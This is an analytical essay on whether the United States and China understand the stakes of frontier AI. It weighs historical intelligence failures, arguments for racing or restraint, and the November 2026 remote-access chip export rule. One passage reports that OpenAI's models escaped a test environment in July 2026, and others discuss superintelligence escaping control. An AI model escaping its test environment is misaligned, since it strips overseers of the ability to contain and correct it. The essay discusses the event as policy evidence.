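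Leitenberg (2009), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of Bioterrorism*, argues that overheated American warnings provoked al-Qaeda's efforts. The letter is unusually direct evidence, because rivals rarely write down where they got an idea. But the evidence is a single sentence, and al-Zawahiri may have been simplifying for a colleague. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo began trying to make biological weapons in 1990, so terrorists could evidently become interested in them without the warnings of the late 1990s. Leitenberg was also criticising the $57 billion that the US government had authorised for biodefence since 2001, which gave him a reason to stress the harm that warnings did.

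Al-Qaeda's efforts were incompetent and failed. The American warnings had made the weapons sound much easier to produce than they were for a group with little scientific skill. US officials overestimated the terrorists' capability and overlooked the possibility that the group had not yet noticed the weapons' potential.

A warning can do this only if its audience learns something new from it. Al-Qaeda had no research institutes and little knowledge of biology. A government with its own scientists and spies has much less to learn, so the letter is weak evidence of whether American chip controls had a similar effect on China. But such a government can still learn how seriously its rival takes the subject.

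### Limits of the comparison with AI

These cases are famous because officials were wrong, so they can't show how often officials misjudge a rival. Correct estimates attract less attention, such as Britain's broadly correct view before the First World War that Germany was building a fleet to challenge its own. The errors also went in different directions. American officials overestimated Germany's intention to build a bomb, then underestimated how quickly the Soviet Union could produce one, and in the late 1950s overestimated how many missiles the Soviets meant to build. The errors often suited the people who made them. Compton wanted a faster project and the Air Force wanted more missiles, while Groves had reason to think that the secrets and ore he controlled would preserve the American monopoly. An estimate of Chinese AI, whether high or low, deserves more suspicion if its author would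 gain from it.

AI capability is easier to observe than a wartime weapons programme. Many Chinese developers publish their models, so foreigners can test them, whereas Groves had to infer the state of German research from a physicist's travels. But the missile gap suggests that knowing more about a rival's capability may not prevent misjudgement. American analysts had good reason to think that the Soviet Union could build hundreds of missiles, but they wrongly assumed that it had decided to.

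Another difference is that private companies are developing AI. Nobody would have built an atomic bomb for commercial reasons, so the American project needed a government that feared an enemy. AI companies have customers and investors, and would probably continue even if the US government concluded that China was not racing. Correcting a mistaken belief about China might therefore slow AI less than correcting the belief about Germany in 1942 would have slowed the bomb. It could still affect how much risk companies take and how much governments help them.

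In 2022, Ord hoped that AI would escape the arms-race dynamic of the 1940s, because the world was not on the brink of total war and AI was not a weapon. That hope looks weaker now that American officials openly describe AI as a race with China. RAND compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and judged none of them a perfect analogue. One reason is that governing physical things, such as uranium, differs from governing software, which people can copy. AI involves both, since chips are physical, like uranium, and a published model can be copied, like an encryption program.

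The cases are also weak evidence about whether rivals will believe that AI is dangerous. In most of them, officials feared what an enemy would do with a weapon. The closest parallel is the worry among Manhattan Project physicists that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, which would have killed everyone regardless of who had built the bomb. The physicists' calculations satisfied them that this would not happen. AI researchers have no comparable calculation for whether a superintelligence would escape control, so two governments could study the same evidence in good faith and still disagree about the danger.

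## The arguments for assuming and for discounting a rival's understanding

Officials usually have to write a restriction before they know what a rival believes. They can assume that the rival fully understands the stakes, or they can judge its understanding by its conduct. Judging by conduct has led many observers to conclude that China understands less than Americans suppose, or has other goals. Some who hold this view want Washington to hold back so that it does not start a race, while others could cite the same conclusion as a reason to tighten controls before Beijing recognizes the stakes.

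### Assuming that the rival understands

The argument for assuming goes as follows:

1. Rivals can read the same public evidence about AI as everyone else.
2. A rival that has missed its meaning could change its mind faster than anyone could build a restriction.
3. Underestimating a rival costs more than overestimating it.
4. Restrictions should therefore treat the rival as though it already understands.

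Dario Amodei made a version of this argument on ChinaTalk in early 2025. He reasoned that if the United States and China were level, AI's economic and military value would make it rational for both to keep pushing, so they would race "by default". He wanted export controls to create a lead of perhaps two years, so that American companies could use six months of it to make their models safe. He based his forecast on what both countries had to gain, so it did not depend on what Chinese leaders had said. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* credits both sides with even more understanding. On its account, Washington and Beijing know that the technology is unsafe, but each is more afraid that the other will get it first.

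Governments can read the same evidence and disagree about it. American officials have far better access to the leading laboratories than anyone in Beijing. Yet Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, dismissed imminent AGI as "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong", according to Transformer's 2026 history, *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. An official in Beijing could easily conclude the same. Leading Chinese scientists also have doubts. Zhu Songchun, who runs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award for computing, both think that true AGI will need a body and contact with the physical world.

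Those who assume that a rival understands the stakes can reply that a restriction has to last for years, through changes of mind and of government. Several of President Biden's advisers took imminent AGI seriously, but Washington's view changed with an election. Evidence from late 2026 supports this reply. The Party's main theory journal has published a warning about an intelligence explosion, and Chinese companies are openly working on AI self-improvement. It is now safe to assume that Beijing has heard the argument about the stakes, but not that it accepts the argument.

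A rival's leaders can change their minds quickly. Within weeks of DeepSeek's breakthrough in January 2025, its founder had met both Premier Li Qiang and Xi, according to ChinaTalk's staged debate. American restrictions took longer to put in place. A national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, called for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment in 2021, and broad controls followed in October 2022. Nvidia then sold China the H800, a chip whose slower connections kept it within the limits, until a 2023 rule closed the loophole.

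A government that changes its mind about the stakes of AI still has to obtain the chips. Amodei thought China might need 10 to 15 years to catch up in making them. Washington could therefore draft a rule, hold it back and issue it at the first sign that Beijing's view was changing. ChinaTalk suggested watching for the government or major investors pooling resources while changing their public tone.

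This plan fails if the signs arrive late, and Harithas warns in a paper for CSIS that the United States may discover major Chinese advances only one or two years after they happen. It also fails if buyers stock up in the meantime. Amodei pointed out that a company that owns enough chips can make "model after model", whereas a company that rents computing power can lose it instantly. Waiting for proof is therefore risky for exported goods, but much less so for services that the seller can switch off.

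### Which mistake costs more

The claim that underestimation is the costlier mistake does most of the work in this argument, because it lets a government assume awareness even when it thinks awareness unlikely. Let p be the probability that the rival understands the stakes. Let U be the cost of underestimating a rival that does understand, and O the cost of overestimating one that does not. On average, assuming awareness is the cheaper policy when

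pU > (1 − p)O, which simplifies to p > O/(U + O).

If underestimating a rival's awareness does nine times as much harm as overestimating it, a government should assume the rival is aware once it puts the chance of that above 10%. The threshold rises to 50% if the two mistakes are equally harmful, and to 67% if overestimating is twice as harmful.

The case for assuming that a rival understands the stakes is that a country that loses its lead to a rival with decisive power may never get another chance, while overestimating the rival's understanding seems to lose it only some chip sales and goodwill.

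Overestimation can do far more harm than that. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which American controls and Chinese countermeasures provoke each other, and names the Taiwan Strait as a place where a cornered China might look for leverage. In October 2025 China claimed authority over any product containing at least 0.1% Chinese heavy rare earths, metals used in high-performance magnets. President Trump threatened new tariffs in return almost immediately, as Froman noted in *China, the United States, and the AI Race*, a column for the Council on Foreign Relations. Chip controls were only partly to blame, since Beijing was also responding to American tariffs.

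Another drawback is lost cooperation on safety. The Wire China lists two examples: the United States put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on a trade blacklist, and the international network of government AI safety institutes left Chinese institutions out. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* also attributes slower work on an international safety framework to US–China competition. These losses matter most if Chinese officials do worry about losing control of AI, because they would then have been willing partners.

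Overestimating a rival's understanding does the most harm when it leads a government to relax its own safeguards to keep up. If American companies skip tests to beat a rival that isn't racing, and lose control of a model as a result, the mistake could be as harmful as the worst result of underestimation. The two harms rise together partly because, as *The Manhattan Trap* argues, the assumptions that make a race worth winning also make it extremely dangerous. Someone who raises U by assuming superintelligence would be more decisive has to raise O as well, so the ratio may hardly change.

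The premise therefore holds for only some measures. Guarding models against theft by a rival that has no interest in them wastes some money. Building faster out of fear of a rival that has not started adds danger for no benefit, and may provoke the rival's own build-up, as the missile gap possibly did. Amodei's plan is meant to avoid this by using part of the lead to work on safety. But someone has to choose to do that, and Rendall and colleagues think the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what its makers intend.

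A government can also make a serious mistake by overestimating how well its rival understands the danger. If Washington assumed that Beijing shared its worry about losing control of AI, it might accept a loosely monitored pact with a government that saw only the benefits.

Events in 2026 have raised O. In early 2025 Amodei thought the evidence of danger was nowhere near strong enough to make two superpowers pause, but he expected to learn a lot more within a year or a year and a half. Within that period, in July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment. The escape made the dangers of hurrying easier to see, though it did not demonstrate a threat to civilisation, which Amodei had said would be needed. By November he was proposing speed limits, while still assuming that China would compete.

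### Discounting the rival's understanding, for the sake of restraint

The argument for restraint starts from what China does:

1. China's conduct shows that it has aims other than being first to AGI.
2. Talking and acting as though it were racing may make it race.
3. Restraint at home costs little, even if this reading of China is wrong.
4. The United States should therefore stop using a race with China as a reason to weaken safety rules or refuse cooperation.

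Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, has done more than anyone to develop this position. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) separated the risks of talking about a race from the risks of running one. They accepted that the talk partly reflected "real shifts in strategy", including China's ambitious national goals. Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, which he circulated in 2025. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he concluded that the story of China racing to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

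He also co-wrote the article in The Wire China and the research behind Transformer's history, and most of the academic papers on this side of the argument cite him. The agreement among these sources is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent, though he may still be right.

The evidence about China's conduct is fairly good. Transformer finds no mention of AGI or superintelligence in the AI+ plan. Transformer also notes that China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, and that the Five-Year Plan of March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. A Chinese expert at a dialogue in Tokyo said that some people in China are interested in AGI but that the idea does not drive Party policy, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different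 Ends in AI*. Froman reports that China's factories installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, compared with about 34,000 in the United States.

A shortage of chips could produce much of the same conduct, whatever Chinese leaders believed. ChinaTalk's Believer also objects that people worry about AI threatening human survival only if they already think it could become enormously powerful. By that reasoning, the warning in *Qiushi* in November 2026 is evidence of belief in powerful AI, and against the claim that Beijing thinks only of robots and factories. But the warning also makes restraint more promising, because a government that fears losing control has a reason to cooperate. Rendall and colleagues, writing a month before the article appeared, judged that China did "not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". The article does not overturn that judgement, because it came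 with no sign of a state project to build superintelligence.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) makes the same case with a definition, quoting a passage that says "A race needs at least two competitors trying to win." The passage adds that the real race is among companies based mainly in the United States. If so, American restraint towards China would not slow those companies much, because they would still be competing with each other.

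### Whether talk of a race creates one

The most important claim in the argument for restraint, and the hardest to test, is that talk of a race creates one. Transformer's history shows how such talk spread in Washington. In 2017 China's State Council announced that it aimed to make China the world leader in AI by 2030. The same year Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that his company needed billions in government money to keep pace. One official later concluded that Altman had been making a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead.

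After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, some of Biden's officials came to believe that AGI was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly and that the first country to get it would dominate permanently. Under Trump, several senior officials rejected the idea that AGI was imminent but kept the idea of a race. They redefined winning as getting the world to run on American technology, and cited China as a reason to remove regulations rather than to restrict chips. The two administrations thus used the idea of a race to justify nearly opposite policies. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done", Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer.

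This explains why American officials would hear the warning constantly whether or not it was true. It doesn't show that the idea is false, since people can also profit from a true warning.

Chinese leaders might take American talk of an AI race as evidence that AI is decisive. They might also conclude that the United States will never agree to limits, so waiting for an agreement is pointless. The talk also weakens Chinese advocates of caution. In July 2025 the US government published an AI Action Plan that opened by declaring a race for global dominance. Sacks was then at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where a Chinese participant complained that the plan made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. CNAS's *Killer Apps* had warned in 2019 that the story of an AI arms race created new risks.

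*Against racing to AGI* sets out the incentives with invented payoffs. It begins with a standard prisoner's dilemma. Two states get 3 each if both hold back and 2 each if both race, while a state that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Racing is then the better choice whatever the rival does. The paper lowers the payoff when both race from 2 to 1, because a race makes catastrophe more likely. It also lowers the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 3, because being first may not bring dominance. The first state's payoffs become:

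| First state's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 1 |

Racing is no longer better than holding back if the rival holds back, but it is no worse, and it is still better if the rival races. A state that even slightly doubted its rival's restraint would therefore race if its choice had no effect on what the rival did. The case for restraint in this table depends entirely on each state's ability to influence the other's choice.

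A small effect on the rival may not be enough to make restraint the better choice. Let a be the chance that the rival races if the first state races, and b the chance that it races if the first state holds back. The first state's expected payoff is 3 − 2a from racing and 3 − 3b from holding back, so holding back is better only if b is less than two-thirds of a. If racing would make the rival 90% likely to race, restraint has to bring that below 60%. According to the paper, readers should rely on the order of its payoffs and not their size, so the two-thirds threshold is only an illustration.

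The first two premises are also in tension. The people who say that talk of a race creates one also say that China still isn't racing, yet Americans have talked loudly about a race since 2017 and have restricted chips since 2022. If nine years of such talk have not produced a race, the effect must be weak, slow, or dependent on something else.

Their best reply is that talk about AI's stakes persuades only when the technology makes it believable. A Chinese official in 2018 could dismiss American speeches about world-changing AI as salesmanship, but the same speech is harder to dismiss in late 2026, when the models are far more capable. If so, the danger is growing and is greater than past experience suggests. That is plausible, but the models' progress may then be what mainly persuades Chinese officials, and quieter American politicians would not stop it. The talk also had an earlier and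 better-documented effect in the United States. When California considered SB 1047, a bill to require safety tests for powerful models, opponents warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI", and the bill did not become law.

### What restraint costs if the reading is wrong

Some arguments for restraint don't depend on what China believes. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the view that countries must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. Giving up oversight makes sense only if a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, if oversight slows development a lot, and if a lead gained without oversight makes a country safer. Abiri rejects all three claims, and even someone certain that China was racing could accept this reasoning.

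Abiri points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. That figure is now old, and the gap has not closed since, so American companies have kept a short lead. How much that lead matters depends on whether self-improvement lets the leader widen it.

Abiri also argues that good rules can speed innovation, because companies waste less time on uncertainty. Much of the supporting research concerns environmental rules, such as emission standards that encouraged electric cars. Carmakers had decades to adapt, but AI companies lead their rivals by only months, so the comparison is weak for any rule that imposes a long delay. It is stronger for rules that only specify which tests companies must run.

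The argument about security is the most convincing of the three. Abiri warns that future models could guide even modestly funded groups through making a biological weapon. These groups are distinct from the Chinese state, so screening orders for synthetic DNA and testing models for dangerous biological knowledge protect Americans from them whatever Beijing thinks about AGI. Abolishing such checks to beat China would expose Americans to biological attacks in order to counter a different threat. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, argues more broadly that a strategy built on an incomplete understanding could turn out far worse than the threat.

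### Discounting the rival's understanding, for the sake of advantage

The same low estimate of China's awareness can support a much more aggressive policy:

1. China has been slow to see what is at stake.
2. It will see it sooner or later.
3. Controls work best before it does, because an inattentive government stockpiles less and retaliates less.
4. The United States should therefore tighten controls now, and say as little as possible about why.

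Hardly anyone publicly defends relying on a rival's failure to grasp the stakes, and doing so would defeat the purpose by alerting the rival. Leopold Aschenbrenner came close in 2024 when he warned that the Chinese Communist Party would "wake up to AGI", though he wanted a huge and very visible build-out of American computing power. The American chip export controls of October 2022 are also consistent with this approach. According to Transformer, concern about AGI was part of the motive, and the controls came out a month before ChatGPT and six months before China's Politburo first used the term AGI in public. There is no sign that officials timed the controls to precede Chinese awareness of AGI.

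Advocates of restraint and advocates of early controls agree that China has been slow to recognize the stakes of frontier AI, but they disagree about what would change that. If American restrictions and speeches would be the main cause, Washington should hold back. If China will recognize the stakes anyway, because anyone can see that the models keep improving, holding back only wastes the time before it does.

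The sequence of events gives some support to both arguments. The Politburo's call to develop AGI came soon after ChatGPT, and Xi met DeepSeek's founder soon after its breakthrough, so impressive products seem to have drawn more attention than rules did. What Chinese leaders appear to have learned from the controls is that America would cut off their supplies, and they could act on that without expecting AGI soon. When the Politburo held a study session on AI in April 2025, the state broadcaster's headline, as Rinehart reports it, began with self-reliance.

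Secrecy is the weakest part of a plan that relies on a rival not understanding the stakes. The government has to tell exporters what they may not sell, companies lobby over the rules, and officials talk to reporters. By January 2025, members of Biden's team had told Axios that they planned each step to stop China from getting ahead in AI. A government that wants its rival to stay unaware also has to keep quiet about the danger, since good evidence that AI could escape control is also evidence that it could be very powerful. That silence rules out the shared alarm that Amodei thought might one day persuade both countries to slow down.

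This argument is much weaker in late 2026 than it was in 2022. Chinese leaders now treat AI as a top priority, and the Party press discusses self-improving systems. Some advantage could remain if the leadership still thinks AGI is decades away. But a policy that depends on a rival's inattention is a poor choice once the rival is plainly paying attention.

### Krejsa's question

In spring 2025 Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon asked a panel in Washington why the American lead in AI had not already destabilised relations with China more. If Xi Jinping believed what American laboratories were saying, he should have found that lead almost unbearable. Rinehart, who reported the exchange for the American Enterprise Institute, says the panel largely left the question unanswered. Both camps have to explain why China has been so calm.

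Rinehart's own explanation for the calm, which requires no hidden motive, is that Beijing wants AI adopted throughout the economy and is much less interested in AGI. At the annual meeting of China's legislature in 2024, most delegates regarded AGI as a distant goal, although some had supported a moonshot a year earlier.

Xi might also have heard the laboratories' claims and not believed them. Their executives were raising money, and even an American official had taken Altman's warning about China for a sales pitch. Washington has since given Beijing further grounds for doubt by allowing Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which would be strange if it believed the chips could help China build a decisive weapon.

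A leader who believed in AGI could still think a short lead was harmless. Froman asks what would happen in six months to put the winner in a completely different position. *Against racing to AGI* gives two reasons to think a follower could keep up: companies' security in 2025 was too weak to stop a determined state from stealing their models, and a follower can also use distillation.

Or Beijing may have been alarmed but had no good way to show it. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks could destroy an American AI programme, and bombing data centres would risk nuclear war. If so, outsiders could infer very little from Beijing's apparent calm. But an alarmed government with few options should at least want every chip it could get, yet Beijing restricted imports of the H200 when Washington permitted them.

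Harithas raises the more worrying possibility that China is hiding both its weaknesses and its strengths to avoid a clash before it is ready. It might, for example, conceal a giant data centre inside an aluminium smelter, where heavy electricity use would look normal. This could be true, but silence and activity would both fit it equally well, so it deserves little weight until somebody finds such a site.

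The last answer is that China has reacted, but outside AI. Its rare-earth rules of October 2025 came five months after Krejsa's question and threatened the supply of materials that American chips and weapons depend on. Froman considered that China might be trying to slow American AI, but also that it might want something to trade away, or leverage over unrelated issues such as Taiwan.

Disbelief in the stakes and confidence that it could follow quickly best explain the rival's calm in 2025, and neither explanation requires a secret programme. Since then, Party writers have described an intelligence explosion in print, yet as of spring 2026 Transformer had found no concerted move by the state to centralise computing power. If those writers meant the warning seriously, either the leadership does not share their view or it has decided that a race would make the danger worse.

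### Measures that work under either assumption

A government that can't tell whether a rival understands the stakes can look for measures that would leave the country better off than doing nothing either way.

| Measure | If the rival understands | If it does not | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect models from theft | Closes its cheapest way to catch up | Still stops criminals and other states | Passes |
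| Share methods for controlling AI | Makes a racing rival less likely to cause a catastrophe | Makes its ordinary products safer | Passes, if the methods add little capability |
| Screen orders for synthetic DNA | Protects against terrorists | Protects against terrorists | Passes |
| Watch how the rival uses its chips | Shows how far it has got | Gives early warning of a change | Passes |
| Stop describing AI as a race | Costs little | Avoids encouraging one | Passes |
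| Start a crash programme to build AGI | May keep the lead, with more risk | Creates a race that did not exist | Depends on the guess |
| Threaten to sabotage a rival's superintelligence project | May deter it | Looks like unprovoked aggression | Depends on the guess |
| Pause alone for a long time | May let the rival overtake | Costs little | Depends on the guess |
| Impose a new ban on chip sales | Cuts its supply | Cuts its supply, but may start a national effort | Depends on the guess |

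Of the possible restrictions, protecting models has the clearest case. *Against racing to AGI* cites a framework with five levels of security, in which only the highest can stop the most determined attacks by a well-resourced state. In 2025 the leading companies were generally at level two or three. Better security also reveals little about AGI, because any company guards valuable software.

Sharing safety research has support from people who disagree about whether China is racing. Rendall and colleagues, who think it is not, argue that no country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. They compare such sharing to the United States giving the Soviet Union information during the Cold War about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Amodei, who thinks China will race, said he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's safety methods. The main risk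 is that a method for making a model obey also makes it more useful, including to an army. A government could reduce that risk by sharing ways to test for dangerous behaviour before sharing ways to train it out.

Watching a rival's conduct improves the guess about what it understands. The Americans of 1942 assumed the worst about Germany for more than a year before setting up a dedicated group to investigate. Today's equivalent would be to track whether Chinese chips are moving from scattered data centres into a few very large ones. Such tracking would not catch everything if Harithas is right about concealment.

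The threat of sabotage depends on the rival's beliefs more than any other measure in the table does. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed "mutually assured AI malfunction", in which states deter one another from building superintelligence by threatening to disable any project that tries, first with covert sabotage and, as a last resort, with physical attacks. This can work only if every government involved sees superintelligence as a threat to its survival and knows that the others do too. A government that saw its data centres as ordinary industry would treat an attack on them as an act of war.

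The measures that pass are also less ambitious. They would make theft and accidents less likely but would not determine who leads or how fast anyone advances. A government can't avoid guessing about chips by doing nothing, because if it keeps selling them, it is betting that the rival will not put them to decisive use.

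## Export controls as a brake on rivals and as a signal to them

The United States has withheld its best AI chips from China since October 2022. Each rule reduced what Chinese companies could buy and, because it was public, also gave Chinese officials evidence of how the US government views AI. Analysts can roughly estimate the effect on supply from chip counts, but to judge what Chinese officials learned, they have little more than the dates of Chinese programmes and the behaviour of Chinese companies.

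### How the chip rules developed

Few companies can supply the chips that frontier models need. Nvidia and AMD, both American, design most of them, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan with machines from a handful of American, Dutch and Japanese suppliers. The US government can therefore intervene at several points. An American exporter needs a licence to send the listed chips to China, and a foreign owner needs one to re-export them there. The US government also claims authority over chips that foreign factories make with American technology. Chinese companies keep the chips they bought before a rule took effect, but they can't replace them with the next generation, so the shortage gets worse each year.

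The Biden administration issued the first broad export controls in October 2022 and extended them in October 2023 and December 2024, according to ICLE's *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*. In January 2025, just before leaving office, it added the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the trend since 2022 as a steady expansion, "albeit in fits and starts".

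Throughout this period, the controls did not cover remote access to chips. In 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, decided that supplying computing power over the internet was not an export. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese developer that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could therefore rent them in someone else's data centre in, for example, Malaysia.

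### The November 2026 rule

BIS released a rule in mid-November 2026 to close this gap, and it took effect on 19 November. The agency acknowledged in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the sender knows that it will supply a significant volume of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those countries. BIS will consider applications case by case, so this is not a complete ban.

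"Significant" means more than 12 million units of *total processing performance*, which multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H200, the Nvidia chip at the centre of the argument over sales to China, rates about 15,800. The threshold is therefore about 760 H200s, less than 1% of a 100,000-chip cluster. According to Morrison Foerster, data centres networked to work as a unified whole count together, so operators can't avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's work between them.

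The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. For example, the operator of an Indonesian data centre built for local customers needs a licence before renting more than the threshold to a Chinese company. Operators that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions". BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that suggests products and videos, because it does not consider them the same threat to national security.

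A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if exporters file reports. The rule also makes it harder for Chinese designers to have advanced chips made abroad. Foreign factories must presume that certain chips are meant for AI data centres and now have fewer ways to show otherwise.

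### Where H200 licences stand

While Washington was preparing to restrict rentals, it was allowing some sales. In December 2025, President Trump approved sales to China of Nvidia's H200, which is older than the company's current Blackwell chips. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption that it would refuse licences for such sales with case-by-case review. The conditions in the Federal Register (2026) include having an outside laboratory test every shipment and listing any remote users in China. The chips also had to pass through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

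From December 2025 to May 2026, the Commerce Department approved shipments of 879,000 H200s and similar AMD chips to Chinese companies, out of more than 3.4 million that exporters had asked to send. The House Foreign Affairs Committee released these figures in November, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Nearly a third of the approved chips were for four companies on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies: Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD. If all 879,000 had arrived, they would have added almost a fifth to the 4.6 million chips that CSIS projected for China at the end of 2025.

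Few of Nvidia's H200 chips reached China. Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, called the quantity "trivial" in July. Beijing was partly responsible. By August it was approving imports case by case, and ByteDance and Tencent had to keep most of their American-licensed allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips each, outside the mainland. James (2026) judged in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that Nvidia was already too late because Chinese chips had taken the market.

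Nvidia still sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in its third quarter, then stopped. Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, announced the halt on 17 November, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). The January policy remains in place, so a later chief executive could resume sales without any change in the law.

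### Estimates of the compute gap

The *compute gap* is the ratio of the computing capacity available to American developers to that available to Chinese ones. In December 2026 Rhodium Group estimated how the gap would change under two policies. Under a transactional policy, Washington would let Chinese companies rent American chips, but only through large American cloud providers. Under strict enforcement, it would close off rentals and smuggling and withdraw the H200 licences. The gap in 2030 also depends on how quickly China expands its own chip production.

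| US policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese output grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7x | 5x | 3x |
| Strict enforcement | 12x | 17x | 5x |

Strict enforcement has its most reliable effect in 2027, when it doubles a gap that would otherwise be 6x. By 2030, Chinese factories matter more than American enforcement. Rhodium thinks the most likely result is an inconsistent policy somewhere between the two, because Washington fears Chinese retaliation and the White House's technology advisers keep changing.

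In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, had only about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and even its best ones use more energy for the same work. For a single huge training run, this comparison of individual sites may be more informative than national totals. It can't show what Chinese companies could do by linking several sites, or by renting abroad before the new rule.

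Neither estimate measures the quality of Chinese models, which lagged by only months during 2026. One reason the lag was so short is efficiency. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* describes how DeepSeek, short of chips, changed its algorithms in ways that made its models much cheaper to train and run. But American companies can adopt published methods too, and the company with the most chips gains the most from a method that doubles what a chip can do.

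### What a rival can learn from a control

A rival can learn from an export control which input is scarce, how much the controller values it, and what reasons the controller gives for restricting it.

An enforceable rule has to define the scarce input precisely. The October 2022 rules set limits on both a chip's processing power and the speed of its connections to other chips. Readers could infer that American officials thought fast connections were important for training large models. Chinese engineers already knew that these connections mattered, since they were buying the chips. Officials who set budgets may not have known, and confirmation from a foreign government would have given them more reason to listen to an engineer asking for money.

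An export control also shows what the government imposing it values, because it means giving up billions of dollars in sales. By the same reasoning, the decision to sell H200s in return for a 25% tariff suggested that Washington cared less about withholding the chips. A Chinese official comparing January's rule with November's could reasonably conclude that Washington was undecided or that its departments disagreed.

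A rival can learn why a controlled input matters from the *stated reasons* for the control. BIS explains that advanced models could help an adversary develop weapons of mass destruction, coordinate cyber-espionage and spread disinformation. These reasons would strengthen a rival's belief that AI is valuable, since most of them describe what a state could gain from it. A rival is less likely to learn from them that AI might escape everyone's control. If the United States gave this danger as its reason for a rule, Beijing could easily object that American companies are building the same systems.

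The wording of the November rule complicates the signal. Under a presidential order, BIS now writes "Super Intelligence" wherever it used to write "artificial intelligence", so the rule refers to "advanced SI semiconductors". Someone who did not know about the order might think that the United States was restricting chips because it expected superintelligence soon.

Some politicians welcome the signal. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), wrote in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the rule "sends a message to the CCP" that America is serious about closing loopholes. That message is about American resolve, which a rival may be unsure of even if it understands everything about AI.

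The American controls on encryption in the 1990s show how much an export threshold can reveal. For most of the decade, US companies could freely export most encryption software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. The limit gave foreign buyers reason to distrust that software, since it implied that American intelligence agencies were comfortable with keys of that length, presumably because they could break them. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, broke one in about eight days using ordinary workstations and a couple of larger machines. The mathematics behind stronger encryption was already public, and foreign companies offered products that used it. The US government dropped most of the limits in 2000.

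Chips are much harder to copy than encryption software, so a signal about chips does less immediate harm. A rival that learned in 2022 that it needed advanced chips still had to build the factories to make them.

### Whether controls caused China's drive for self-reliance

China's goal of self-reliance in chips is older than the export controls. According to Contrary Research's *Drawing Geopolitical Boundaries*, China published a national plan for integrated circuits in 2014 and set up a $26.1 billion state investment fund, aiming to lead every part of the supply chain by 2030. That was eight years before the October 2022 rules and well before anyone in Washington restricted chips for fear of AGI.

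Later spending is harder to interpret. The fund raised about $29 billion in 2019, a few months after the United States restricted sales to Huawei, and about $47 billion in 2024, after the first two sets of AI chip rules. These increases are consistent with American pressure driving Chinese spending. But the fund's three fundraising rounds came five years apart, which is also consistent with a regular schedule, so the size of the last round is better evidence of a reaction than its date.

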